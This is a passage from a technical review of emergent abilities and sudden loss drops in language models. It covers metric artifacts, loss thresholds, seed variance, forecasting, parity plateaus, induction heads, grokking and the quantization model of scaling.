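| Maths word problems with written-out steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
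| Word in Context, whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The entries span a factor of about 28,000 in compute, so abilities do not all begin at one scale. Some techniques also helped only above a certain scale. For example, further training on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, and helped only at about 68 billion. But another team soon got the same benefit with an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design.

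Wei and colleagues anticipated the objection that marking a long answer right or wrong as a whole may hide small improvements that add up. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as small models got larger, even while the models' scores stayed near chance. They still thought the marking didn't fully explain the sudden gains, because scores had also jumped on multiple-choice tasks, where partial credit doesn't arise.

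### How marking can turn a steady gain into a jump

In 2023, three Stanford researchers developed the objection into a full argument. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from a loss that falls smoothly as the model grows, for example:

L(N) = (N/c)^α, with α below zero

As the number of parameters grows, the loss per token on the correct answer, L, falls smoothly. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the chance of getting one token right is p = exp(−L), which rises smoothly as L falls. If an answer has n tokens and earns a mark only when all of them are right, the expected score is about pⁿ. This assumes that the errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

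For an answer of ten tokens, the figures are:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.1 | 90% |

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and is scored as correct only if every token is right. Raising the accuracy per token from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the expected number of errors from five to two and raises the score by about 11 percentage points. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the score by about 56 points, even though it removes less than one expected error.

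Small tests make the early progress even harder to see. A model in the top row gets about one answer in a thousand right, so on a test of 200 questions it will most likely score zero and appear to lack the ability. Developers also build few very large models, so a graph may have no points on the steep part of the curve.

The commenter janus used the same multiplication for tasks of a hundred steps, but considered the jump a real change in how useful the model is. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute it to the scoring. Both can be right, since a model may suddenly become worth using without any sudden change in the network.

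Multiple-choice questions need a different version of the argument, because the answer may be a single letter. The usual grade depends only on which option has the highest probability. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 10% to 30% while a wrong option has 35%, the model still gets no credit. A small further rise, past 35%, then gets full credit.

If the argument is correct, a measure that gives partial credit should remove the jump. For long answers, Schaeffer and colleagues used token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. For an answer of n tokens, each correct with probability p, this distance is roughly n(1 − p), so it falls linearly as p rises. For multiple choice they used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the correct value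 (1 for the right option, 0 for the others).

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers and adding pairs of four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy, which counts only fully correct answers, rose abruptly with model size, while edit distance improved steadily. With many more test questions, every model, even the smallest, scored above chance on accuracy. This second result is more telling because it came from measuring more precisely without changing the scoring rule. But the test can't show how steeply accuracy rises between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, because it included no models between those sizes.

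The scoring also can't account for the whole rise. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from under 1% to 8% and then 80%. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, its accuracy per digit rose from under 22% to 43% and then 93%, which is much more gradual but still fast.

BIG-Bench allowed a broader check because its tasks use 39 preferred measures between them. At most five showed any sign of a jump. In a hand-labelled list of jumps, more than 92% occurred under just two measures: multiple-choice grade and exact string match, which gives a mark only if the answer is identical to the expected one. BIG-Bench often marks one task in several ways, and the jumps were mostly absent under the other measures, which suggests that the share isn't high simply because many tasks use those two. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score for tasks on which LaMDA had jumped,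 the jumps disappeared.

Some of the list may also be due to chance, since with at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about ten model families, a few combinations will look abrupt by luck. The paper puts the number of combinations at around a million, but its figures multiply to 88,000.

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. As small networks that compress and rebuild photographs grew, their average error fell smoothly, but the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff rose abruptly. Counting a network as correct only if it recognised every handwritten character in a set had a similar effect. These experiments show that scoring alone can create a jump, but not that it created the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that scoring explains some of those jumps, not all of them.

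### Jumps that remain under finer marking

A better test needs many more points along the curve than the published model families offered. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch with the same design, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained three of these, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested a saved copy about every 43 billion tokens.

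On eight of the twelve tests, including general knowledge and reading comprehension, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam collection called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability the model gave to the right option, which can show even a tiny gain. This probability also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of the four options 25% on every question. (The right option contributes 0.75² and each wrong one 0.25².) A model that starts out confidently wrong can reach 0.75 just by becoming unsure. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement under the Brier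 score could have come from this.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also found that a jump remained on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, when models were scored by the probability they assigned to the correct answer.

These results are limited to multiple choice. Du and colleagues did not apply finer marking to the maths problems, where the objection is strongest because a model has to get several steps right. It's also unclear what a model learns when it starts to score above chance on MMLU. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, link the jump to the format, since a model may know the material before it learns to reply with a letter. The format can't be the only cause, because Du's models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format. Du and colleagues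 suspect that MMLU is harder.

No one knows how many of the 2022 jumps would still appear under finer scoring. Zhao and colleagues say 8% of the abrupt BIG-Bench cases would, citing Schaeffer and colleagues. But Schaeffer and colleagues found only that under 8% of the jumps occurred outside the two most common measures, and some of the remaining measures also exaggerate small gains.

Finer scoring can reveal progress that a crude score hides. On MMLU, however, the finer measure was also flat before the models improved, so a lack of progress on both measures does not necessarily mean that a training run has stalled.

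### Plotting scores against size, compute or loss

Parameter count is a poor guide to when an ability appears. In results collected by Wei and colleagues, Chinchilla beat chance on MMLU with 70 billion parameters, GPT-3 with 175 billion and Gopher with 280 billion. Their training compute was much closer, at 3 to 5 × 10²³ operations. Compute is not always a good guide either. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did not, though it had fewer parameters and less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training text may explain this, or design details such as splitting numbers into single digits.

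Scores follow a model's loss more closely than its size. When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, the points for their 1.5-, 6- and 32-billion-parameter models fell on the same curve, so a small model that had trained for long enough did as well as a larger one with the same loss. They also trained 28 models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters on no more than 500 billion tokens each. All of these stayed close to chance on the four harder tests, though some were as large as the 1.5- and 6-billion-parameter models that rose above chance after training on trillions of tokens.

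A threshold in loss can still look like a threshold in size. If the amount of text is fixed, the loss falls along a curve as the model grows, and it reaches a threshold η when

N ≥ N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

L∞ is the floor that the loss approaches as the number of parameters grows, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. Training on more text lowers the floor, so a smaller model can reach a loss of η. Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with a lower loss have it and those with a higher loss don't. OpenAI has since claimed that abilities of its own models appeared at particular loss values.

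The figure of 2.2 applies only to one mixture of text and one tokenizer. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models, that differed only in their training text. When they measured both versions' loss on the same held-out web text, the second began to score above chance on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. The models had learned different things from their training text, and a single average loss could not capture the difference.

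The choice of held-out text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison between models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compares the scores of models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a question-answering test called CoQA. The RedPajama models scored higher at the same loss on C4, but the C4 models scored higher at the same loss on computer code.

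### Training the same model many times

Most published graphs show one training run per model size. A number called the seed determines each run's random starting parameters and the random order of its training text. Runs that differ only in their seeds can produce models with different abilities, so a jump between two sizes may be partly due to luck.

Zhao and colleagues measured this on transformers small enough to train hundreds of times. In one experiment they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that couldn't, with few in between. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trains only one model of each size will usually see the most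 common outcome.

Suppose that 30% of training runs succeed at one model size and 70% at the next. A lab that trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed, which looks like a threshold. It has a 42% chance of seeing no change, and a 9% chance of seeing the smaller model succeed and the larger one fail.

The models still fell into two groups, those with the skill and those without it, when scored on a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token in the answer. This counts against the view that finer scoring will smooth out every jump. It also counts against reading a jump as the size at which the skill becomes possible. Successful models first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads (the parts of a transformer that look up earlier tokens) per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. There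 was a real limit below that, and models with one layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, though they got sums of familiar lengths right.

Zhao and colleagues imitated repeated runs of a real language model by putting random values in the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. They did this 80 times for each setting, each time continuing training on news text mixed with some MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mix, most of the half-billion-parameter models scored near zero on MMLU. When they made up 10%, the models split into one group scoring near zero and another scoring 25% or above. Once the share of questions passed 20%, all the models scored around 25% or better. With a model three times the size, no group scored near zero when questions made up 10% of the mix.

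A score near zero is worse than guessing and means that the model did not produce a valid choice, so the split was mainly between models that had relearned the format and models that hadn't. These runs also shared nearly all their starting parameters, unlike separate runs from scratch. Still, the groups remained when the team measured the loss on the correct answers, and in a statistical test, such a pattern had less than a 0.1% chance of arising if there were only one group.

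The losses of the 80 runs on ordinary training text, by contrast, were distributed in a single smooth hump. Models with almost the same loss could therefore get very different MMLU scores, which qualifies Du's finding that models with equal loss get equal scores. That finding may hold on average, or well past a threshold, while scores near the threshold depend on the random seed.

A grammar experiment showed that training runs can also differ in what they learn. The task was to turn statements into questions, and the training examples fit both the correct rule of English and a cruder rule based on word order. Most six-layer models applied the correct rule to every new sentence, while a few always applied the cruder rule and scored zero. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70% because they followed neither rule consistently.

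### Why a smooth measure does not make an ability predictable

Schaeffer and colleagues recommend smooth measures for forecasting. But as Snell and colleagues point out, people often care about the all-or-nothing result. A program with one wrong token may not run, and an invoice with one wrong digit is wrong. Converting a forecast of the smooth measure back into an all-or-nothing score magnifies any error. If a developer expects the next model to get each token right with probability 0.95, give or take 0.03, the score on a ten-token answer could be from 43% to 82%.

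Forecasting the probability of the right option isn't enough to predict a multiple-choice score, because the score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. Wei and colleagues similarly saw the loss on the correct answers to their six BIG-Bench tasks improve in small models, but could not tell from this at what scale the scores would begin to rise.

Snell and colleagues tried another way to forecast. They gave models further training on the task itself, known as finetuning, and found that finetuned models left chance earlier, at a higher loss, than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt. The more examples they used for finetuning, the earlier it happened. This makes it possible to work backwards. They described the score as

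score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

which is flat at B until the loss L falls to E and then rises in a straight line. They estimated how E moves with the number of finetuning examples, and extended that trend back down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

They fitted the method using saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model that scored at or very near chance on all four tests, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each forecast of E was within 0.1 nats of the true value. Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in scale, so the forecasts are less precise than they sound. They estimate that 0.15 nats separate LLaMA 2, a 70-billion-parameter Meta model, from a version with about 325 billion parameters.

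The method also works only over short distances. On MMLU it needed models with about a quarter of the compute required to score above chance (a factor of 4.3). The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on a test of grammatical judgement and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. OpenAI has reported forecasts across a factor of 1,000, but for tasks on which its models already scored above chance. Snell and colleagues also made one forecast that they could not check, for a hard programming test called APPS. The largest LLaMA 2 solved 0.16% of the problems, and they predicted that models trained on the same text would rise above chance at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

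Scores above chance aren't always predictable either. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how scores follow loss and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to use. They then compared ten tasks that also appeared in a second study, and three behaved differently there. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in the other, where the models had a different number of answer options.

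The 39% applies to those models and tasks, and a different selection could give a much higher or lower figure. One of the three mismatches arose because the models in the second study were too similar in loss to show a trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Other irregular results might disappear if the models covered a wider range of losses. But forecasts matter most before anyone has trained the larger models, when a developer can't know whether a given task is one of the regular ones.

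### What a jump in the score reveals about the network

A score can rise suddenly without any sudden change inside a network. Small gains per token can add up, or a model that already knows the material can learn to answer in the right format. When a graph compares models of different sizes, the jump lies between two separately trained networks, so it may not correspond to any event in the training of either.

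Snell and colleagues found that finetuning on a few hundred examples was often enough to move the threshold. The ability may already have been present and the examples brought it out, or the examples may have sped up a change that further pretraining would have caused anyway. The researchers say they don't know which.

A smooth score can also hide sudden gains. If a network learns a thousand separate facts, each suddenly but at a different time, its average score will rise steadily. Zhao's average across seeds was smooth for a similar reason, since it combined models that could do the task with models that couldn't.

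*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps but not all. It cites abrupt changes within single training runs, both in internal representations and in the loss, which the choice of measure could not produce. The review describes it as an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the network's internal mechanism. To find out, researchers would have to examine a network before and after its score rises.

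### Which claims survive

GPT-3's gain in arithmetic no longer looks sudden when it is scored with a different measure, although the underlying improvement was fast. The flat stretch on MMLU remains when the measure changes, and it appears whether scores are plotted against model size, compute or loss. Where it falls is less certain, because that depends on the training text and, at least in small models, on the random seed.

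The claim that an ability requires a particular number of parameters has the least support. Longer training or better text can give a smaller model the ability, and models of identical size can differ in whether they have it. Some minimum size is still needed, but it may be far below the size at which the ability usually appears. The claim that models with equal loss have equal abilities holds fairly well when they share a design and training text, except close to a threshold. Nobody knows how far these findings about seeds apply to the largest models, because training one many times would cost too much.

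## Why loss can stay flat and then fall suddenly during training

Loss can also fall abruptly within a single training run, after staying almost flat for most of it. The choice of scoring method can't explain this, because the loss reflects even small gains in the probability of the correct answer. Researchers have studied such plateaus mostly in small networks on artificial tasks, where they know the solution and can check how close the parameters are to it.

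### A task that gives no partial credit

The clearest example is parity. The input is a string of n random bits, and the answer is 1 if a fixed set of k of those bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The training data consists of many strings with their answers, but doesn't mark which k bits matter.

Suppose the answer depends only on bits 4, 17 and 32 of a 50-bit string. A network that uses only bits 4 and 17 predicts no better than one that ignores the string, because bit 32 equals 1 in half of the strings and reverses the answer in those strings. The network's lowest possible loss is ln 2, or about 0.693, which it gets by giving each answer a probability of 50%. A network that uses bits 4, 17 and 33 does no better. The loss falls below 0.693 only when the network uses all three correct bits.

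About 25 examples are enough to identify the three bits that matter. There are 19,600 ways to choose three bits from 50, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so a program could find the right set by checking them all. Neural network training can't search like this because it learns from averages over many examples. If some of the answers are wrong, the number of steps such training needs must, according to theory, grow as n raised to a power that increases with k.

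Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that ordinary networks come close to this limit. They tried 15 set-ups on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, in which only two, three or four bits affected the answer. With a suitable learning rate, every set-up solved every version within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. Nearly all the training curves showed a long stretch of apparent failure, then a rapid drop in errors. In two set-ups with an unusual kind of neuron, the errors fell steadily from the start, so the plateau depends on the network as well as the task.

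Experiments by Barak and colleagues suggest that the network does not find the right bits by changing at random. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any other, so some of their million runs would have finished almost at once, but none did. The time a run took depended mainly on its random starting parameters and much less on which examples it was trained on. Making the network wider would give a random search more chances to succeed, but it stopped helping beyond a certain width.

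### Progress that the loss does not show

Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that parameter would change the loss. In the parity task, the gradient contains a little information about the answer from the first step, even though the loss of a wrong guess contains none.

Suppose a neuron adds up five bits, each +1 or −1, and switches on when the total is positive, and two of those bits decide the answer. Under a simple loss that Barak and colleagues use for this case, the average gradient on the weights of those two bits is three times as large as on the other three and has the opposite sign. This is because the neuron's on-off state depends slightly on every bit. Training therefore strengthens the two relevant weights and weakens the others long before the network predicts anything correctly. With longer strings or more relevant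 bits, the difference is smaller, and the network needs more examples to distinguish it from noise.

A gradual change in the weights can still produce a sudden drop in errors. Barak and colleagues analysed a simplified network that splits the string into k blocks, each with one relevant bit, takes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the sums together. The weight on each relevant bit then grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. With three blocks and all weights starting at 1,

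dw/dt = w², so w(t) = 1/(1 − t)

The relevant weights take half a unit of time to double, a quarter to double again, and an eighth for the next doubling. The weights on irrelevant bits don't change. But each block has many irrelevant bits, and the network's answers remain close to random until the relevant one stands out against all the others combined. With 10,000 bits in each block, the network spends about 97% of its training time reducing its error rate from 50% to 49%, and the remaining 3% reducing it to zero. The paper proves a general version of this result for three or more relevant bits.

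In real networks, the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value rose gradually while loss and accuracy were flat. This distance also differed between networks that were learning parity and networks trained on noise, so it reflected more than random drift.

Parity is an extreme case, because in ordinary text a partly correct guess nearly always lowers the loss. Barak and colleagues leave open how many language tasks resemble parity. Training can still stall on tasks where partial knowledge helps, but by then the network has already learned something and reduced its loss.

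### Stalling at a simpler predictor

One such task uses artificial sequences, each generated by its own random rule for how the next token depends on the last few, say three. The network can't rely on memorising one rule, so it has to work out the current one by counting which tokens followed which earlier in the sequence.

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) trained a transformer on this task in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, and its loss fell in steps. The loss flattened near that of a predictor that only counts how often each token appears, and later near that of one that counts which tokens followed earlier occurrences of the last token. It flattened again near the loss of a predictor that uses the last two tokens, then reached the loss of one that uses the full three.

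To see why training slows at each step, suppose that "stop" always follows "red light", "go" always follows "green light", and both phrases are equally common. A network that uses only the last token gives "stop" and "go" a probability of 50% each after "light". Training on "red light" raises the probability of "stop", and training on "green light" lowers it by the same amount. These updates cancel, so the average gradient is close to zero. The network could do better by using the colour, but while it relies almost entirely on the last token, small parameter changes towards using the colour barely affect its predictions.

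Varre and colleagues proved that these shorter-context solutions are near-stationary points, where the gradient is almost zero. It reaches zero only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large parameters, so in practice training slows down without stopping. The proof covers a simplified transformer with two attention layers, and it doesn't establish how long a run will spend near one of these points. Varre and colleagues also cite evidence that large language models learn simple n-gram patterns before more complex ones, which fits Gwern's account of a model learning letter frequencies before words and words before sentences.

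The same network can move from one predictor to the next abruptly or gradually on the same kind of task, depending on its training data. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. If the training data included enough different rules for this dependence, the loss stalled near the level reached by counting single tokens, then dropped sharply as the network began to count pairs. If there were few enough rules to memorise, the network moved gradually from using single tokens to using pairs.

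### What a transformer does during the plateau

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) looked for behaviour common to loss plateaus on different tasks. Their main task gives a small transformer 16 numbers and asks for 16 outputs. The first output copies the first number, and each later output is the sum of the number in the same position and the one before it, minus 17 if the sum is 17 or more. For example, an input beginning 5, 9, 14 should give an output beginning 5, 14, 6. The transformer got new random examples at every training step, so it couldn't succeed by memorising them.

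During the plateau the network already had a partial solution. On the main task it copied the first number correctly, and when the task was to add two four-digit numbers, it first learned the leading digit of the sum, which can only be 0 or 1. Its other outputs on the main task were mostly repetitions, and within about 50 steps roughly 80% of neighbouring outputs were identical. The hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each position inside the network, had also become nearly parallel. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, rose to about 0.95. A network that represents every position almost identically can hardly give different answers at different positions.

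The network gradually learned to attend to the one or two inputs that each output depends on. The share of attention on those inputs rose from near zero to about 0.8 over the run, and much of the rise came while the loss was barely changing.

Gopalani and Hu tested whether slow learning of attention was causing the plateau by changing the attention directly. When they multiplied the attention on the correct inputs by ten from the start, the network learned faster, and the similarity of its hidden states peaked only briefly, at about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the plateau much longer. The plateau almost disappeared when they gave a new network the attention weights and embeddings (the number lists that stand for tokens) from a trained one and trained the rest from scratch. Starting with only the trained embeddings, or only the trained layers that process each position separately,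 did not remove it. These results are better evidence than the timing alone, but Gopalani and Hu don't know why attention is slow to learn.

The same symptoms appeared in copies of real language models saved early in training. In four Pythia models (an open family built for research) with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity of the hidden states rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps, and many answers consisted of one token repeated. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 by step 600. So large models go through this condition too, but leave it very early. The similarity alone doesn't show that their loss stalled, or that slow attention was responsible.

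### Induction heads

The best-studied sudden change in language model training is the appearance of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once and the text now reads "Mrs", an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely.

This takes two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer adds a record of the previous token to each position, so the position holding "Dursley" also records that "Mrs" came before it. When "Mrs" appears again, the head in the later layer attends to the position with that record and raises the probability of "Dursley". The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so it is not a stored table of common phrases.

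*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) examined 34 transformers over the course of training. It measured a model's gain from context as its loss on the 50th token of a text minus its loss on the 500th. This gain was below 0.15 nats until the models had read about 2.5 billion tokens, and reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion. Induction heads formed in the same period. For a large model, this is only the first 1% or 2% of training.

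The change appears as a bump in the overall loss curve, a short stretch where the loss falls more steeply than just before or after. Everywhere else, the curve keeps flattening out. Most single abilities affect too few tokens to show up in the average loss, but copying from context helps wherever names and phrases recur, which is nearly everywhere. Copying can also make predictions worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

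Transformers with one layer had no bump, no induction heads and little gain from context, however long they trained. The two-step account predicts this, because the second head needs the output of the first, which must be in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues then changed the design so that a single head could look up a position by the token before it. With this change, one-layer models made the jump too, and deeper models made it earlier than before. In small models made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all the gain from context.

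The evidence is weaker for large models, because the team did not run that test on them and saved only about 15 copies per run. Something else might also have caused both changes. For example, the models may have learned at that moment to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads and other useful circuits possible at the same time. The jump also cannot explain why GPT-3 was so much better than GPT-2 at learning tasks from its prompt, because the gain settles at about 0.4 nats in both small and large models. But this measure may miss later progress, since taking 0.4 nats off an already low loss is probably harder.

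### When one jump depends on another

A second example from real text involves grammar. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT models, which fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence instead of predicting the next one. The loss dropped steeply in two stages between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. First, some attention heads began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the models started to do well on BLiMP, which tests whether they prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Both changes remained abrupt on continuous measures, so they are not the kind of jump that Schaeffer and colleagues attributed to scoring.

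Chen and colleagues added a loss term that penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words, to test whether the first change was needed for the second. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds.

| Attention between linked words | Loss | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Punished throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
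| Punished for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Penalizing this attention pattern throughout training removed the jump in grammar scores. The researchers call the pattern necessary for complex grammar, which slightly overstates the result. The penalized models still scored 67%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, and the researchers acknowledge that these models eventually find other ways to represent some of the grammar. In ordinary runs with different seeds, models with more of this attention were no better at the task.

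The timing of the penalty matters more for interpreting a flat curve. When the penalty blocked the attention pattern, the models found another strategy at around 6,000 steps. If the researchers lifted the penalty before then, the pattern appeared as usual and was even stronger. If they waited until well afterwards, the pattern never rose suddenly, even without the penalty. Models performed worst when the penalty ended during the change of strategy.

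### Grokking

Grokking differs from the plateaus described so far, in which the network also does badly on its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small datasets generated by simple algorithms. The networks soon fitted the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, their accuracy on new examples rose to 100%. Smaller datasets required more training. Barak and colleagues produced the same delay on the parity task by reusing a limited set of examples.

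The delay depends on the set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from the algorithmic tasks. They trace it to the overall size of the network's weights. Above a certain weight size, a network can fit its training data equally well with larger or smaller weights, but it does well on new data only near one particular size. A network whose weights start too large can therefore fit the training data quickly but take much longer to reach the size at which it also does well on new data.

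Grokking applies less directly to pretraining than the other cases do, because it requires a network to see the same examples many times, and language models usually see most of their text about once. But it shows that a network may keep changing in important ways after its training loss has leveled off.

### How many sudden gains add up to a smooth curve

If networks learn some things suddenly, the smooth scaling laws need explaining. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a network's knowledge consists of separate facts and skills, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first. If these frequencies follow a power law, the total loss does too.

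Suppose each example needs exactly one skill, and the skill in place k on the list is needed with probability

p(k) = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let the loss on an example be b before the network has the skill and a afterwards. Once it has learned the first n skills, the average loss is a plus (b − a) times the share of examples that need a skill further down the list. Replacing the sum over those skills with an integral gives

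L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^−α

This has the same form as one term of a scaling law, with a as the irreducible loss.

Suppose α = 1. The most common skill is then needed in 60.8% of examples, the tenth most common in 0.61% and the hundredth in 0.0061%. Suppose also that the network does no better than a coin toss on each skill, with a loss of 0.693, until it has seen 1,000 examples of that skill, and that its loss on the skill then drops to zero.

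| Training examples | Skills learned | Examples that need an unlearned skill | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,645 | 1 | 39.2% | 0.272 |
| 164,000 | 10 | 5.79% | 0.0401 |
| 16.4 million | 100 | 0.605% | 0.00419 |
| 1.64 billion | 1,000 | 0.0608% | 0.000421 |

From the second row on, a hundred times as many examples cuts the loss to about a tenth, so the loss follows a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. But the model learns each individual skill suddenly. If tested only on the hundredth skill, it would guess until it had seen 16.4 million examples and score perfectly from then on. The first skill is an exception to the smooth decline in average loss because learning it cuts that loss by 0.42 all at once. Induction heads may similarly be visible in real loss curves because they help with so much of the text.

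Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of this kind from 500 parity tasks, each using a different set of three bits out of 100, with task frequencies that followed a power law. As they increased network size, training time or the number of examples, the average loss fell roughly as a power law, while the network went abruptly from failing to succeeding at individual tasks. So the mechanism works when the data have the right structure, but it is much less certain that natural text has that structure.

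Measured frequencies give the theory some support. The researchers grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters of a small Pythia model they affected, and many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered list. The group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the match is loose. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) later applied the theory to game-playing networks and found that the frequencies of board positions in Connect Four and Pentago also follow a power law.

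The single-token results are less favourable to Michaud and colleagues' theory. Across Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell over several sizes, and only a few tokens showed a sudden drop at one size. Michaud and colleagues can explain this by saying that most tokens need many skills at once, though they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Some of the sudden drops could also be noise, because there was only one training run per size.

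The theory's prediction about exponents also seems to fail. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters and needs the same number of examples, the data exponent should equal α/(α + 1), where α is the parameter exponent. The corrected constants for DeepMind's scaling law have a parameter exponent of 0.348, which implies a data exponent of 0.258, but the fitted value is 0.366. This mismatch counts against this way of linking skills to parameters and data, which the researchers offer only as one possibility. The broader idea that small jumps add up to a smooth curve could still be right.

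Some skills also depend on others, although the formula treats them as independent. An induction head is useless until a head in an earlier layer has learned to record the preceding tokens, and BERT's grammar scores rose only after its attention had changed. A common skill that depends on a rare one would therefore appear later than its frequency suggests.

### Reading a flat curve

A flat loss curve shows that the network's predictions have stopped improving on average, but the parity and attention experiments show that its parameters may still be moving steadily towards a solution. This movement is hard to use to predict a drop. Measuring attention on the correct inputs requires knowing which inputs are correct, and researchers know that only for tasks they can already solve. They can measure how far the weights have moved for any task, but in a large model the weights are always moving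 for many unrelated reasons. Comparing the flat loss with that of a simple predictor, such as one that counts pairs of tokens, can show what the network has learned so far, but not whether it will improve further.

Some plateaus last too long for the eventual drop to be useful, and others never end. There are 19,600 ways to choose three bits from 50 but about 10 billion ways to choose ten, so loss on the ten-bit problem might stay flat for as long as anyone could afford to train. A one-layer transformer and a two-layer one both gain little from context for about the first 2.5 billion tokens, but only the two-layer model improves after that. The BERT runs that found another strategy first were stuck for a different reason. The same network would have learned the attention pattern from the same text if early training had gone differently, so in such cases starting again may help more than continuing.

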